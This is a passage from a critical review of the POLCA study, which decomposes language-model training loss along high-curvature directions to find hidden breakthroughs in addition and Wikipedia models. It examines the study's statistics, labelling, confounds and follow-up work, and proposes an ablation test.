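Hidden breakthroughs occurred in 35.5% of POLCA's clusters, with the greatest acceleration coming after step 1,000 on average. None of the exact-loss clusters had one.

The exact loss produced only two clusters, so finding no late drops among them is weak evidence. If each had a 35.5% chance of a late drop, there would be about a 42% chance that neither had one. The comparison with random directions is much more informative. Only 3.1% of clusters from random directions had a late drop, compared with about 30% from high-curvature directions, even when the algorithm visited the checkpoints in random order. High curvature therefore matters for finding late changes, although it isn't necessary for finding carries.

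These late changes are less clearly moments of learning. Even a flat, noisy curve has a point of greatest acceleration, which would be a false break, and over 10,000 steps these false breaks would fall at step 5,000 on average. If 80% of the tokens in a cluster had a real break at step 200 and the other 20% had false ones, the average break would be at step 1,160, and the cluster would count as a hidden breakthrough.

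Directions of high curvature are especially likely to cause this problem, because the weights tend to swing back and forth along them during training. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore drop directions along which the average projected loss rises. But if a swing has no lasting effect, the average will end slightly lower about as often as slightly higher, so this filter would remove only about half of such directions.

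The test would be stricter if it used the median break instead of the average, because a minority of noisy tokens can shift the median less easily. It could also require the projected loss to stay down for, say, 1,000 steps after the drop. Reporting purity and timing for the same clusters would help too. A cluster with many carries and a cluster with a late drop both support the method, but only a cluster with both would show that the exact loss hides a late step in learning to carry.

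### Grammatical groups in Wikipedia text

For natural language, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tracked the loss on 12,600 tokens. Clustering the exact loss again gave two groups, one of padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length, and one of tokens that continue a noun, such as the later pieces of a long name. Their loss visibly dropped only very early in training.

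POLCA started with 30 directions and dropped four along which the average loss rose. Its clusters include the word "of", punctuation after a noun phrase, commas after a parenthetical phrase, and names in foreign languages. Two clusters moved in opposite ways along one direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues labelled one as appositives (phrases that rename the noun before them) and the other as similar phrases that aren't appositives, such as items in a list. They resemble the opposing groups that Rosenfeld and Risteski found, where a weight change that helps one group harms the other.

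The researchers labelled the clusters in two stages. First, a program tagged each token and the three before it by part of speech. If one or two tags covered at least 70% of a cluster at any of these four positions, the cluster received a simple label. The researchers then refined the label by hand after reading the ten examples closest to the cluster's centre. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label.

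That number is less impressive than it sounds, because some labels are easy to get. The paper shows clusters for six directions, and five include a cluster of repeated newlines or padding. All the tokens in such a cluster are the same, so they share a tag. A weight change that makes newlines more likely will lower the loss on every newline, even if the model uses different clues to predict them.

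The hand-written labels are also open to interpretation. One of the examples closest to the centre of the appositive cluster is "A diaeresis, a type of diacritic", which fits the label well. Another is "Air Force Instruction 36-2406: Officer and Enlisted Evaluation", which is a title after a colon. Someone who saw only the examples might have chosen a different label. It would be better to have a second person pick out tokens from each cluster using only its label, and compare their success with that on clusters of random tokens.

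Frequency is a more serious problem here than in the addition task. Newlines, commas and "of" are among the most common tokens in Wikipedia, and names in foreign languages are among the rarest. Kangaslahti and colleagues report no comparison between tokens of equal frequency. They tested random directions only on the addition task, so it is unclear whether the grammatical groups depend on high curvature. Repeating the labelling with random directions would be the easiest of these checks, since the model and its checkpoints already exist.

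The experiment couldn't have found rare mechanisms, because a cluster had to contain at least 300 tokens, or 2.4% of the sample. It probably couldn't have found induction heads either, because the model trained on about 115 million tokens, while the induction bump in Olsson and colleagues' models began at around 2.5 billion. Even if copied words had formed a cluster, the labelling program would probably have missed it, because they can be any part of speech. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that their labels miss many skills.

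### Other limits and later work

Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the choice of directions an open question. One high-curvature direction may combine several concepts, and directions that aren't perpendicular might separate them better. They also expect difficulties with larger models, because finding the directions would take more computation and larger models usually have fewer checkpoints. Widely spaced checkpoints would make the formula for the projected loss and the timing of drops less accurate. Random directions would avoid the extra computation, but the late drops would mostly disappear.

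Some of the paper's settings are inconsistent, so the released code is the better source for anyone repeating the study. For addition, the paper gives the gap between checkpoints as both 5 and 20 steps. For Wikipedia, it describes a new direction every 750 steps, which would give about 19 directions over 14,000 steps, not the stated 30.

A brief search found no replication by another group and no use of POLCA on a larger model. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) cites both POLCA and LCA, but is about how models memorise text. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the POLCA study as showing that average loss curves hide sudden gains in particular skills. Saphra co-wrote both papers, so this isn't independent support. Biderman and colleagues also warn that even broad findings about training can depend on the random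 seed, and the POLCA results don't include a comparison between seeds.

Wang and colleagues later plotted the losses of single tokens in larger models. They didn't test POLCA, but their plots show that exact losses can drop late in training, at least in a much longer run. In Kangaslahti and colleagues' study, averaging the losses of thousands of tokens in two broad clusters may have hidden some late drops.

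*What do Language Models Learn and When?* compares the order in which models reach fixed levels of accuracy on a set of tasks. The order was similar across 45 pairs of models (average correlation 0.81), and tasks that combine several skills usually came after the simpler tasks they depend on. Tasks with similar internal representations also tended to improve in similar ways during training, which supports a link between learning curves and what happens inside a model. However, the researchers chose the tasks in advance and measured accuracy on whole tasks, so the result doesn't show that clustering single tokens can discover unknown skills.

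The most useful next experiment would test whether a direction really contains the mechanism. One reason Kangaslahti and colleagues give for splitting the loss is that it could show where in the weights a new skill appears, but they don't report disabling anything. POLCA makes such a test fairly easy, because one can undo the movement along a single direction and leave the rest of the weights alone:

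new weights = current weights − *b* × (*b* · movement since before the drop)

If the direction contains the carrying skill, undoing the movement along it should raise the loss on the carries in the cluster, and the model's wrong answers should mostly be one too low, such as 2 instead of 3 for the tens digit of 478 + 256. On digits without a carry, undoing the movement should lower the loss if the direction only makes the model more inclined to add 1. If the direction helps the model check whether there is a carry, the loss should rise on those digits too, with wrong answers that are one too high. Undoing an equally large movement along a random direction would show how much damage to expect from any change of that size.
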